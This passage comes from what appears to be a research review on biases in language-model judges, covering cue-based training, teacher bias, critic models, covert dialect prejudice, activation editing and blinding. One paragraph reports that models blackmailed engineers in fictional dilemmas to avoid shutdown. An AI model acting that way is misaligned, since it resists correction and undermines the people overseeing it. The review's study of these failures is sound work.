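out of a possible 2. If the label stopped mattering, the expected reward would rise to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and ordinary mistakes would account for the missing 0.2. Training makes rewarded verdicts more likely, so it pushes against the cue effect as well as the mistakes. Only a judge with no cue effect on this pair can earn the full 2.

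The reward has to depend on whether the verdict is correct, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on both versions. The label also has to appear on some wrong answers. Otherwise the judge could earn the full reward on labelled pairs by always choosing the answer marked "GPT-2", which would replace one bias with its opposite.

### Training against twelve known cues

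Ordinary training in how to judge doesn't reliably remove these biases. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, that adds one of 12 kinds of cue to pairs of answers and counts how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong. The cues flipped 42.4% of the correct verdicts from Prometheus 7B and 38.5% of those from Auto-J 13B, two open models trained as judges. For Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size, the figure was 26.9%.

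The researchers then trained judges against the 12 cues. For most of the cues, GPT-4o wrote additional answers that contained subtle errors but prominently displayed the cue, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. GPT-4o also checked that the original correct answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed.

The generative judge first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per cue. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several judgments of each pair and training made the correct ones more likely. The discriminative judges, which output only a score, learned to score the correct answer above all the wrong ones. With one ordinary wrong answer and one that displays a cue, the quantity that training reduces is

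loss = −log[e^(r/0.5) / (e^(r/0.5) + e^(w/0.5) + e^(c/0.5))]

where r is the correct answer's score, w the ordinary wrong answer's and c the score of the wrong answer with the cue. If r = 2, w = 1 and c = 2, the loss is about 0.76. Lowering c to 1 cuts it to about 0.24, so the judge gains a lot by no longer falling for the cue.

The table shows the results in percent. The last column is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a cue.

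| Judge | Training | Accuracy without added cues | Accuracy with added cues | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | Same method, no cue examples | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | With cue examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, discriminative | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, discriminative | With cue examples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
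| Llama-3.1-8B, discriminative | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, discriminative | With cue examples | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning by itself lowered the generative judge's losses only from 26.9% to 26.4%, while reinforcement learning alone lowered them to 12.7%. For the discriminative judges, the examples mattered more than the formula. Adding the cue examples to ordinary training lowered Qwen's losses from 33.3% to 14.4%.

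The training mostly preserved general accuracy. The generative judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on all four general benchmarks than it did with the same training without cue examples. Adding more cue examples reduced accuracy further. When the training data contained as many cue examples as ordinary ones, agreement with the correct verdicts on one benchmark fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

All three judges trained on cue examples scored 5 to 6.5 points higher with the added cues than without them. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both versions. These judges may have learned that a confident tone or a citation is a sign of a wrong answer, since every answer GPT-4o wrote to display a cue was wrong. This habit would mostly raise their scores on the benchmark, because nearly all its cues also favour the worse answer. The pairs with cues may also have been slightly easier,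 because for most cues Zhou and colleagues kept only the altered pairs where a strong model still preferred the better answer.

The test questions came from a different dataset, and a different model wrote most of the cues, so the judges can't have succeeded by memorising particular sentences. But the researchers trained and tested the judges on the same 12 kinds of cue, so the results don't show how the judges would respond to other kinds.

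### Biases that come from the teacher

Developers often train a small judge on judgments from a stronger model, its teacher. Liu, Li and colleagues found that the small judge can also pick up the teacher's preference for its own writing (*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on judgments from either GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. They then tested it on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had written the worse one because it was told to go off topic or include errors.

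Without training, Mistral chose the better answer 32.2% of the time. Training on GPT-3.5's judgments lowered this to 26.9%, and training on GPT-4's lowered it to 18.2%. But training on GPT-4's judgments also raised Mistral's agreement with people on an ordinary benchmark from 57.1% to 70.0%, so anyone who checked only that benchmark would have missed the decline.

Part of the preference seems to come from the written feedback in the training data. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which both teachers reached the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's feedback still did worse on these pairs than the one trained on GPT-3.5's (18.0% against 23.0%). GPT-4's feedback tended to praise features typical of its own answers, such as extensive citations.

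Their remedy adds a second model, the assistant, which doesn't share GPT-4's preference. They first discard examples where the two answers seem too close in quality, using a measure learned from cases where the teacher and assistant agree. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's feedback to account for them. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the judge chose the better answer 39.1% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks mostly held or improved.

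That is more than double the 18.2% from GPT-4's unedited judgments, but still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The result depends on how strictly the first step discards examples. A looser threshold gave 27.7% and a stricter one 23.9%, both worse than the untrained model. Simply using Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher gave 36.0%, nearly as good as the full procedure, though with lower accuracy on most ordinary benchmarks. The researchers tried to correct only a preference for GPT-4, so the result is little evidence about other teachers or cues.

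*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge in three stages, using about 16,000 examples. The model first imitates judgments that follow an explicit rubric. It then learns to prefer a judgment that follows the rubric over one of the same answers that was swayed by order, length or formatting. Finally, reinforcement learning trains it to score single answers consistently with its choices between pairs.

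This training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement with human judgments on one test from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, which was meant to reduce bias, agreement was 75.7%. Scores for single answers matched choices between pairs 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%. The judge also improved slightly on RewardBench, a general benchmark, so the gains in accuracy carried over to outside tests.

None of these figures measures a cue effect. A judge can agree with people more often and still change its verdict when someone reverses the order of the answers or makes one longer, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened before and after training. The researchers' own test set came from the same process as the training data. The second stage could also pass on the bias of a stronger model, because that model produced the preferred judgments, while the rejected ones came from the judge itself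 or a weaker model.

### Training an outside critic

Users of a closed model usually can't retrain it, but they can train another model to check its verdicts. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect bias from length, position, majority opinion and emotional tone. It reads the judge's verdict, writes an analysis and labels the verdict as biased or unbiased. If it finds bias, the judge receives the analysis and evaluates again.

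To create training examples, the researchers ran judges on each pair with and without a cue. They counted a verdict as biased if it was correct without the cue and wrong with it. A reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the researchers kept the roughly 1,670 analyses that reached the right conclusion.

The length test pairs a wrong maths solution of about 139 tokens with a correct answer cut to its final number, about 2 tokens long. In the version without the length cue, both answers contain full working. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly with and without the 8-billion-parameter detector.

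| Judge | Full working | Correct answer shortened | Shortened, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.920 | 0.716 | 0.912 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.930 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.788 | 0.226 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.474 | 0.202 | 0.920 |

For the two strongest judges in the table, the detector restored roughly the accuracy they had without the cue. Telling Llama-3.1-70B in the prompt to avoid the biases raised its accuracy only from 0.562 to 0.576. But with the detector, Llama-3.1-8B ended up almost twice as accurate as it had been on the full solutions, which removing its bias can't explain. The detector may have detected mistakes in the maths that the judge missed, or its analyses may have favoured short answers.

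Yang, Bao and colleagues tested for a shortcut of this kind by training another version of the detector on yes-or-no labels alone. It did well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero when they rebuilt the length test so that the longer answer was always correct. It had learned to treat the shorter answer as correct, a rule that fit its training examples. The version trained on written analyses stayed much more accurate on the rebuilt test.

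All the detector's length examples were maths problems, but it also raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 0.712 to 0.796. Average gains across eight judges were smaller for the other cues than for length, at 9.9 points for majority opinion and 8.5 for tone. Yang, Bao and colleagues didn't test the detector on any new kind of cue. Yin and colleagues later did, and it often made judges worse. Because the detector doesn't change the judge's weights, the original bias returns whenever someone runs the judge without it.

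### Overt and covert bias after general training

Most judges start out as chatbots that developers have already trained to be helpful and avoid prejudice. This general alignment training can reduce the bias a model expresses openly without reducing the bias in its associations or decisions.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. The models tended to describe Black people favourably when asked about them directly, but they associated African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback did not remove this covert prejudice. The models tested are now several generations old.

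*Aligned but Blind*, which Hofmann co-wrote, compares Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, using a direct and an indirect test of bias. In the direct test, the model rated how much it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In the indirect test, it paired "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would agree with about 0% of the statements in the direct test and make the stereotypical pairing 50% of the time in the indirect test.

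| Test | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The researchers think the trained model reads "black" in the word lists as a colour, so the prompt doesn't trigger what it learned about race. Its activations fit this explanation. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%.

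The result with names limits what the study implies for judges, since a judge is more likely to see an applicant's name than the bare word "black". Alignment training carried over to the indirect test once race was clear, and may have over-corrected, as in the hiring tests where Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favour of Black candidates. Some of the 91.4% may reflect the ordinary symbolism of colours. When a prefix made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, the figure was almost the same, at 93.6%. The researchers count any association that someone could plausibly read as racial, regardless of which sense of the word the model used.

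They then fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3 8B on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. The model's rate of stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, and its scores on the direct tests also improved. This training made the model more aware of race, whereas blinding a judge hides the racial cue. In some versions, about 17% of the model's responses to a standard bias benchmark failed to give an answer, compared with 0.7% before training. Training only the first 20 of the model's 32 layers kept that figure to 3.7% with about the same benefit. The model did not grade essays or choose applicants in any of these tests.

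The comparison is hard to repeat on the strongest current models because their developers rarely release the versions from before alignment training. The word-test results from Apsel and Jones suggest that the gap isn't fixed, since turning on reasoning sharply lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score, but they don't show whether alignment training had widened the gap.

### How far training carries

Training against problems other than bias can also improve behavior only on cases similar to the training examples. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models not to behave this way. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

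Training on principles generalised better. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. In related work, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Two judges trained on the same examples of fair verdicts might likewise learn different lessons from them.

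Training a judge on principles might mean training it on explanations, across many kinds of task, of why a verdict should depend only on the stated criteria. The judge would then face cues that the explanations never mentioned. The detector's results are somewhat encouraging, because training on written analyses kept it from using the shortcut that ruined the version trained on labels alone. But it was still unreliable on new kinds of cue, perhaps because every analysis it learned from was about one of the same four biases.

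## Can editing a judge's activations remove its bias?

In hiring tests, editing activations nearly eliminated racial gaps that remained after fairness instructions. Editing works best when researchers know which cue to look for and the model stores little else in the same place. When researchers tried it on a judge that favoured its own writing, it reversed good verdicts along with bad ones.

Steering can show whether a direction affects scores. Removing bias this way is harder because the edit has to run on every input, including those with no bias to correct. Some edits that work well in experiments are therefore unsuitable as remedies.

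### Adding, deleting and fixing

Let v be the activations for one token at one layer, and let u be a direction of length 1 that separates two groups of applicants. The dot product v·u gives v's position along u. Suppose v had only two numbers and u = (1, 0). If one group averages 3 along u and the other averages 1, the midpoint b is 2. The table shows three edits applied to one applicant from each group.

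| Edit | Formula | Applicant at (3.4, 5) | Applicant at (0.8, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of the direction (here −1) | v′ = v + αu | (2.4, 5) | (−0.2, 5) |
| Delete the component along it | v′ = v − (v·u)u | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Fix the component at the midpoint | v′ = v − (v·u − b)u | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |

Adding moves both applicants by the same amount, so they stay 2.6 apart. Closing that gap by adding would mean pushing each group in a different direction, which requires knowing each applicant's group. Deleting and fixing both make the applicants identical along u without that knowledge.

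Deleting the component sets it to zero, but in this example neither group is centred there, so later layers receive a value they would rarely get from a real application. The midpoint between the groups is safer because it lies between values those layers handle all the time. In early tests by Karvonen and Marks, deletion worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, which may make it more sensitive to such edits.

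### Fixing race and gender at a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks therefore chose the third edit, known as affine concept editing. For race, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black and White people. At each layer, average the activations over all tokens for each group, giving m₁ and m₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, so that d = (m₁ − m₂)/(σ + 0.0001). The division stops a few highly variable numbers from dominating, and the small constant prevents division by zero.
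3. Shrink or stretch d to length 1. The result is u.
4. Find the midpoint between the groups, b = (m₁·u + m₂·u)/2.
5. While the model reads a real résumé, replace v with v − (v·u − b)u at every token and every layer.

They did the same for gender and applied both edits together. In the two-number example, the applicant at (3.4, 5) is 1.4 past the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.4 from the first number and gives (2, 5). The second number, which might reflect years of experience, stays the same.

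The test covered four open models, using the realistic prompts that had produced average racial gaps of up to 12 percentage points. After the edit, racial and gender gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the employer was General Motors and the prompt told the model to be highly selective.

The edit also worked on a cue that the scenarios had not used. The race direction came from names, but the edit greatly reduced the models' preference for candidates linked to historically Black colleges on résumés without names. Deleting names can't reduce this preference, because the résumé still shows the college. The result is also the best evidence that the preference had to do with race and not only with the colleges' prestige.

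To check for wider damage, they gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A loss of 3.7 points is large if the same model also has to judge factual answers, though the edit can be turned off for other tasks.

Every prompt also contained an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment shows that adding the edit to an instruction reduces bias much further, but not how well the edit would work alone.

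### What an edit can miss

Return to the two-number example and suppose that the second number also differs between the groups, averaging 5.4 in one and 5.0 in the other. If the judge's score counts that number with a weight of 0.5, the edit leaves a gap of

0.5 × (5.4 − 5.0) = 0.2

even though everyone now has the same first number.

If u pointed exactly along the average difference between the groups, the edit would remove that difference entirely for the texts used to estimate u. But dividing by the standard deviations tilts u slightly away from the average difference, and real résumés can differ from those texts. Editing every layer helps because later layers may rebuild the racial signal along their own race directions, where the next edit removes it. The edits don't remove any signal that lies along other directions.

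Researchers first ran into this problem with word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and deleted it from words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". These words then showed no gender bias when measured along that direction.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether gender could still be recovered from the edited words. They took the 500 words with the strongest male associations before the edit and the 500 with the strongest female associations, then had an algorithm sort the edited versions into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the old associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the old associations of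 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

This is because the edit barely changed how words relate to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A second method did no better. It trained new embeddings to confine gender to a single number that users could drop, but the classifier was still 96.5% accurate without that number.

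Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. They warn that a program screening résumés could still learn to prefer men from the remaining pattern. Their experiments don't show this happening, and Karvonen and Marks measured actual decisions, which is stronger evidence about hiring. But an edit can reduce the measure of bias it is based on to zero while leaving most of the information in place, so that measure can't show whether the edit removed the information or only suppressed it.

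Some patterns can remain even when the group averages match. Suppose the second number is 5 in one group and either 4 or 6 in the other, equally often. Both groups average 5, and no single cut-off separates them, but the distance from 5 identifies the group every time. Some methods guarantee only linear erasure, which means that no weighted sum of the numbers predicts the group. These methods do not remove such patterns, and a language model may still use them because it can compute much more than weighted sums. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removing them as largely an open problem.

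The most ambitious recent attempt comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to turn a model's activations x into a new list of numbers z, and a second to rebuild x from z plus a label c for the sensitive concept, such as gender. Training minimises

(average squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (statistical dependence between z and c)

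where λ sets how much the second term matters. The first term makes z keep whatever the label doesn't supply, and the second pushes out the label itself. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and z is fully independent of c, nothing can recover the concept from z, and z keeps as much other information as possible. Real training only approximates those conditions. In a test on short biographies, the method hid gender while preserving information about profession better than earlier methods did.

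That test used activations extracted from a model rather than editing a judge's activations while it reached a verdict. Karvonen and Marks also point out that most older erasure methods work on a single summary representation of a text. A chat model carries information about an applicant across many tokens, and researchers rarely have a label for each token.

### Nguyen and Tan's race subspace

Nguyen and Tan looked for race through its effect on decisions instead of through average differences. Their search relies on interchange interventions. Suppose the model is considering Connor, and the researchers also have an application from Lakesha with different grades. They first ask what the model decides about Connor's qualifications under Lakesha's name. Then they run Connor's original application but swap in part of the activations from Lakesha's:

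H′ = (Connor's activations outside the subspace) + (Lakesha's activations inside the subspace)

An algorithm adjusts this subspace, a set of directions taken together, until the two decisions match as often as possible. In Gemma 2B, the best results came at the prompt's last token, in layer 10 of 18 for university admissions and layer 12 for hiring.

They then tried replacing the contents of the subspace with their average over applicants of all races and, separately, deleting them. The table shows the BiasScore, which is 0 when equally qualified applicants always get the same decision, and the change in acceptance rate in percentage points.

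| Edit to Gemma 2B | Admissions BiasScore | Admissions acceptance | Hiring BiasScore | Hiring acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | | 8.55 | |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 | +5.0 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.60 | +7.6 | 0.00 | −64.4 |
| Delete a random subspace of equal size | 0.00 | −55.4 | 0.00 | −64.4 |

Averaging cut the BiasScore by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring without large changes in acceptance. But it overcorrected in admissions, where White applicants went from the highest admission rate of the four groups to the lowest (62.0% to 57.5%), while Black applicants went from the lowest to the highest (49.8% to 62.8%). Deletion did even better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone, as did deleting a random subspace. In Llama 3.2 3B, averaging reduced the BiasScore by 32% in admissions and failed in hiring.

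The researchers then tested the subspace found in admissions in other settings. On hiring decisions, averaging it lowered the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67. But deleting a random subspace in the same test lowered the score to 3.95 with a similar change in acceptance, which makes the first result less impressive. When the researchers rewrote the applications as bulleted lists, averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41% to about 4%. When the applications stated race outright, averaging the subspace worked no better than averaging everything in that layer.

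### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

Karvonen and Marks's edit still worked after what looks like a bigger change, from one-paragraph scenarios to full résumés. After reading Nguyen and Tan's results, they chose the invented scenarios partly to test whether their own directions would transfer.

One likely reason for the difference is where each edit acts. By the last token, the model has combined the applicant's race with the qualifications and whatever the prompt asks it to output, and a new layout could change how it combines them. Karvonen and Marks edit every token from the first layer on, so their edit reaches the name before later tokens can draw on it.

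How much each edit changes probably matters too. Nguyen and Tan's subspace takes up almost a quarter of Gemma's dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for anything that helps the search reproduce decisions under one particular prompt. If some of those dimensions encode grades when the layout changes, averaging them would make every applicant look alike, which would fit the mass rejections. A single direction for race can hold much less information about grades.

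The models also differ in size, with 2 or 3 billion weights in one study and 12 to 27 billion in the other. Larger models may represent race more consistently across different kinds of text.

The results differ partly because the studies measure bias differently. Karvonen and Marks compare acceptance rates, so a wrong decision in favour of a group cancels a wrong decision against it, while the BiasScore counts both. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even after averaging, the highest and lowest admission rates in Nguyen and Tan's test differed by 5.3 points, more than any gap that remained after Karvonen and Marks's edit.

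Nobody seems to have run both edits on the same model and prompts. One could start by applying the midpoint edit to Gemma 2B on the bulleted applications, which would take little compute. If the edit worked there, model size would not be the main explanation.

### Steering a judge away from its own answers

Editing suits hiring decisions because an applicant's race should never affect them. A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to edit out, since its own answer is sometimes better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was correct. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge was bad at the task.

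In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove only a judge's unjustified preference for its own writing. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Three other models voted on which summary was better, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They counted Llama's choice of its own summary as unjustified if the majority disagreed.

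They made one steering vector by subtracting the average activations for biased choices from those for unbiased ones. They made another by optimisation, adjusting a vector until it made Llama switch from the biased answer to the other one. They also tried fine-tuning and adding a warning to the prompt. The table shows how often each remedy reversed Llama's original choice. A perfect remedy would score 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the other two.

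| Remedy | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Correct choice of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average-difference vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

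The average-difference vectors mostly changed Llama's answer from "my summary" to "the other summary", whether or not its original answer had been right. This is consistent with the two-number example, since adding the same vector to every comparison shifts them all in the same direction. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that justified and unjustified self-preference may lie along different directions, or not along straight lines at all.

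Fine-tuning corrected only half of the unjustified choices but did far less harm to the good ones. But it had an advantage because it was trained on examples of all three kinds, and the paper doesn't describe a separate test set. The warning reversed none of the unjustified choices. The paper also lists it as reversing every justified one, which is odd because the prompt tells the judge to keep its own answer if that answer is objectively better.

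A bigger problem is that the study treats the majority choice of three models as correct. People who reviewed the comparisons agreed with that majority 80.2% of the time overall, but only 43.8% of the time on the choices the study counts as unjustified. Since each comparison had only two summaries, they presumably agreed with Llama on the other 56.2%. If so, reversing 97% of these choices would have made Llama agree with people slightly less often.

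Several of the same researchers later questioned how much self-preference there was to remove. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and might pick another model's wrong answer just as often. They compared how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference. The preference is therefore real, but many examples used to study it may show incompetence instead. A vector estimated from such a mixture could capture the judge's difficulty with the question as well as its response to its own writing, and steering against that difficulty won't give the judge the knowledge it lacks.

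### Who can use an edit, and on which cues

Editing activations requires access to the model's weights, so users of closed models such as Claude or Gemini can't do it, as *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes. Karvonen and Marks could therefore test their edit only on open models, although the companies that own closed models could apply it themselves.

Editing activations also requires examples sorted by the cue. The transfer from names to colleges shows that an edit can affect related cues that nobody labelled, but it is unclear how far this extends. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, models inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies on anonymised résumés in Singapore, and tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men over Malay and Indian women. A direction estimated from the names of Black and White Americans might not reduce that bias at all.

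Evaluation cues such as citations or reviewers' opinions need their own directions, and each may need several. Xu and colleagues had to choose a separate layer and strength for each cue, with strengths ranging from about 2 for a note about revision to 76 for majority opinion. They present steering as a causal test, not a method for removing bias. Subtracting a cue's direction when an answer lacks that cue could raise the answer's score for no reason, so a remedy would also have to detect the cue or set the activations' component along that direction to a neutral value.

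### Side effects

An edit that reduces one bias can increase another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing bias on one dimension, such as religion, sometimes improved results on other dimensions and sometimes worsened them. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), researchers edited the internal features that contributed most to biased answers. This cut gender and race bias by 6% to 34%, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. But the same approach increased education bias by 75.5%, whereas choosing features by correlation reduced it by 30.7%.

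Better tuning can limit the accuracy lost to editing. *DSO* (2025) optimises its edits directly to reduce bias in models that handle both pictures and text. It reports larger bias reductions than older steering methods, which lost more accuracy when they did reduce bias. Users can also weaken the edits until accuracy on a general test is within one standard error of the unedited model's.

Tuning doesn't help when the cue and the qualification overlap. The proof by Simai and colleagues assumes that the sensitive concept is independent of everything worth keeping, and they acknowledge that otherwise no edit can perfectly erase the concept and perfectly preserve the rest. For example, fluency in Spanish is a relevant qualification for a hospital interpreter, but it is also evidence of ethnicity, so a judge that keeps all the information about fluency also keeps some about ethnicity.

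Editing a direction for competence would be even riskier. The expertise direction that Fuentes and Mueller found responds to irrelevant traits such as race, but also to whether someone works in the relevant profession. Holding it at a midpoint would remove both effects, leaving the judge less able to tell an experienced nurse from an accountant applying for a nursing job.

### Equal treatment and good judgment

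An edit that makes the judge treat groups equally can still change whom it accepts. The table shows the share of candidates each model would interview in Karvonen and Marks's realistic test.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% |

In the simple test, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate moved by more than 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks therefore attribute the larger shifts mainly to the correction of bias. This is plausible for Mistral, because if its 12-point racial gap were closed only by lowering the rate for the favoured half of the candidates, the overall rate would fall by 6 points, close to the actual drop of 6.8.

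Closing the gaps between groups doesn't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B's interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the rate for the disadvantaged half of candidates would add 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. This may have corrected a model that was too strict, or it may have led the model to select people who can't do the job. The paper doesn't compare the decisions with any independent rating of the résumés, and the lack of a gap between groups doesn't show that the decisions are good, because random decisions would also produce no gap.

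## Do blinding, order swaps and panels of judges help?

Each of these remedies works against particular biases. Blinding keeps a cue from influencing the judge if someone can find and delete it, and judging both orders cancels a preference for one position. A panel cancels biases that its members don't share but keeps the ones they do, and a majority vote can make those shared biases worse.

### Hiding the cue

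The best-known example of blinding is the orchestra audition behind a screen. Most US orchestras revised their auditions in the 1970s and 1980s and began using screens so that juries could hear players without seeing them. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used this change to test for bias against women. Their records from eight major orchestras covered 7,065 people, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the paper. The records link people across auditions, so they could compare how the same musician did with and without a screen. This was more reliable than comparing different musicians, since the women who entered blind auditions might have been stronger or weaker players than those who auditioned without a screen.

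Goldin and Rouse concluded that the screen made women more likely to advance and to be hired. The figure people usually quote is for certain preliminary rounds, in which the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing by about 50%, according to NBER's summary of *Orchestrating Impartiality*. This is a relative increase, so a 20% chance would become 30%.

The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he could not work out how Goldin and Rouse had calculated this figure, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). Another critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, cites the paper's own hiring results. Women were about 5 percentage points more likely than men to be hired in completely blind auditions, and the effect across all rounds was about 1 point. Neither result was statistically significant. Goldin and Rouse themselves mention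 large standard errors and one persistent effect in the opposite direction. The study therefore gives some evidence that screens helped women through early rounds, but its estimates are too noisy to show whether screens affected who was finally hired.

For a model judge, blinding can give a stronger guarantee. Let M be a program that deletes the applicant's name, and let T change only the name. Then

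M(T(x)) = M(x)

When blinding removes the name, the judge receives exactly the same text whichever name was there, so the name's effect on the average score is zero. Instructions, training and edits to activations cannot guarantee this.

Masking names doesn't hide other details that suggest an applicant's race. Hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks showed that an applicant's college can still reveal their likely race. A test that only swaps names would miss this, because the two applications are identical once the names are masked. Deleting the college as well would help, but it might remove information about the applicant's training.

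Authorship is also hard to hide. Deleting the label "GPT-4:" stops it from affecting the score, but the answer keeps its style. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers in an anonymous tournament. Compared with the other judges' ratings, GPT-4o underrated its own answers by 38% and GLM-4-Flash overrated its own by 90%. *UDA* also cites earlier work by Koo and colleagues, in which large models favoured their own answers more when the real names were hidden.

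Formatting is easier to hide, because a program can convert every answer to plain text. Soumik recommends making formatting uniform. On 30 pairs with the same content, two people chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, and plain text would be a poor choice for answers that need tables or code.

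### Fixing the criteria first

Blinding isn't possible when the judge needs the revealing information, but the judge can still choose the criteria before seeing the candidates. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in 2005. Their participants decided that the job required whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred gender happened to have, though they didn't see male and female applicants as having different strengths. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

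Claude Sonnet 4 did something similar in the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, where it gave the same debt ratio different importance depending on the applicant's religion. A lender could prevent this by having the model score each criterion and combining the scores outside the model:

total = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here the c's are the scores and the w's are weights fixed in advance, so the applicant's religion can no longer change the weights. It can still change the scores, especially on vague criteria such as "character".

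A rubric in the prompt is a weaker commitment than binding criteria. Soumik asked judges to score five criteria and then give a separate verdict, which did not have to follow from the scores. The judges' agreement with people changed by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points. This result measures accuracy rather than bias, and it does not show what binding criteria would do.

### Judging both orders

Suppose one answer deserves d points more than the other, and the judge adds b points to whichever answer comes first. The better answer's measured lead is d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second, so the average is d. The judge still has its position bias, but the bias cancels out of the average.

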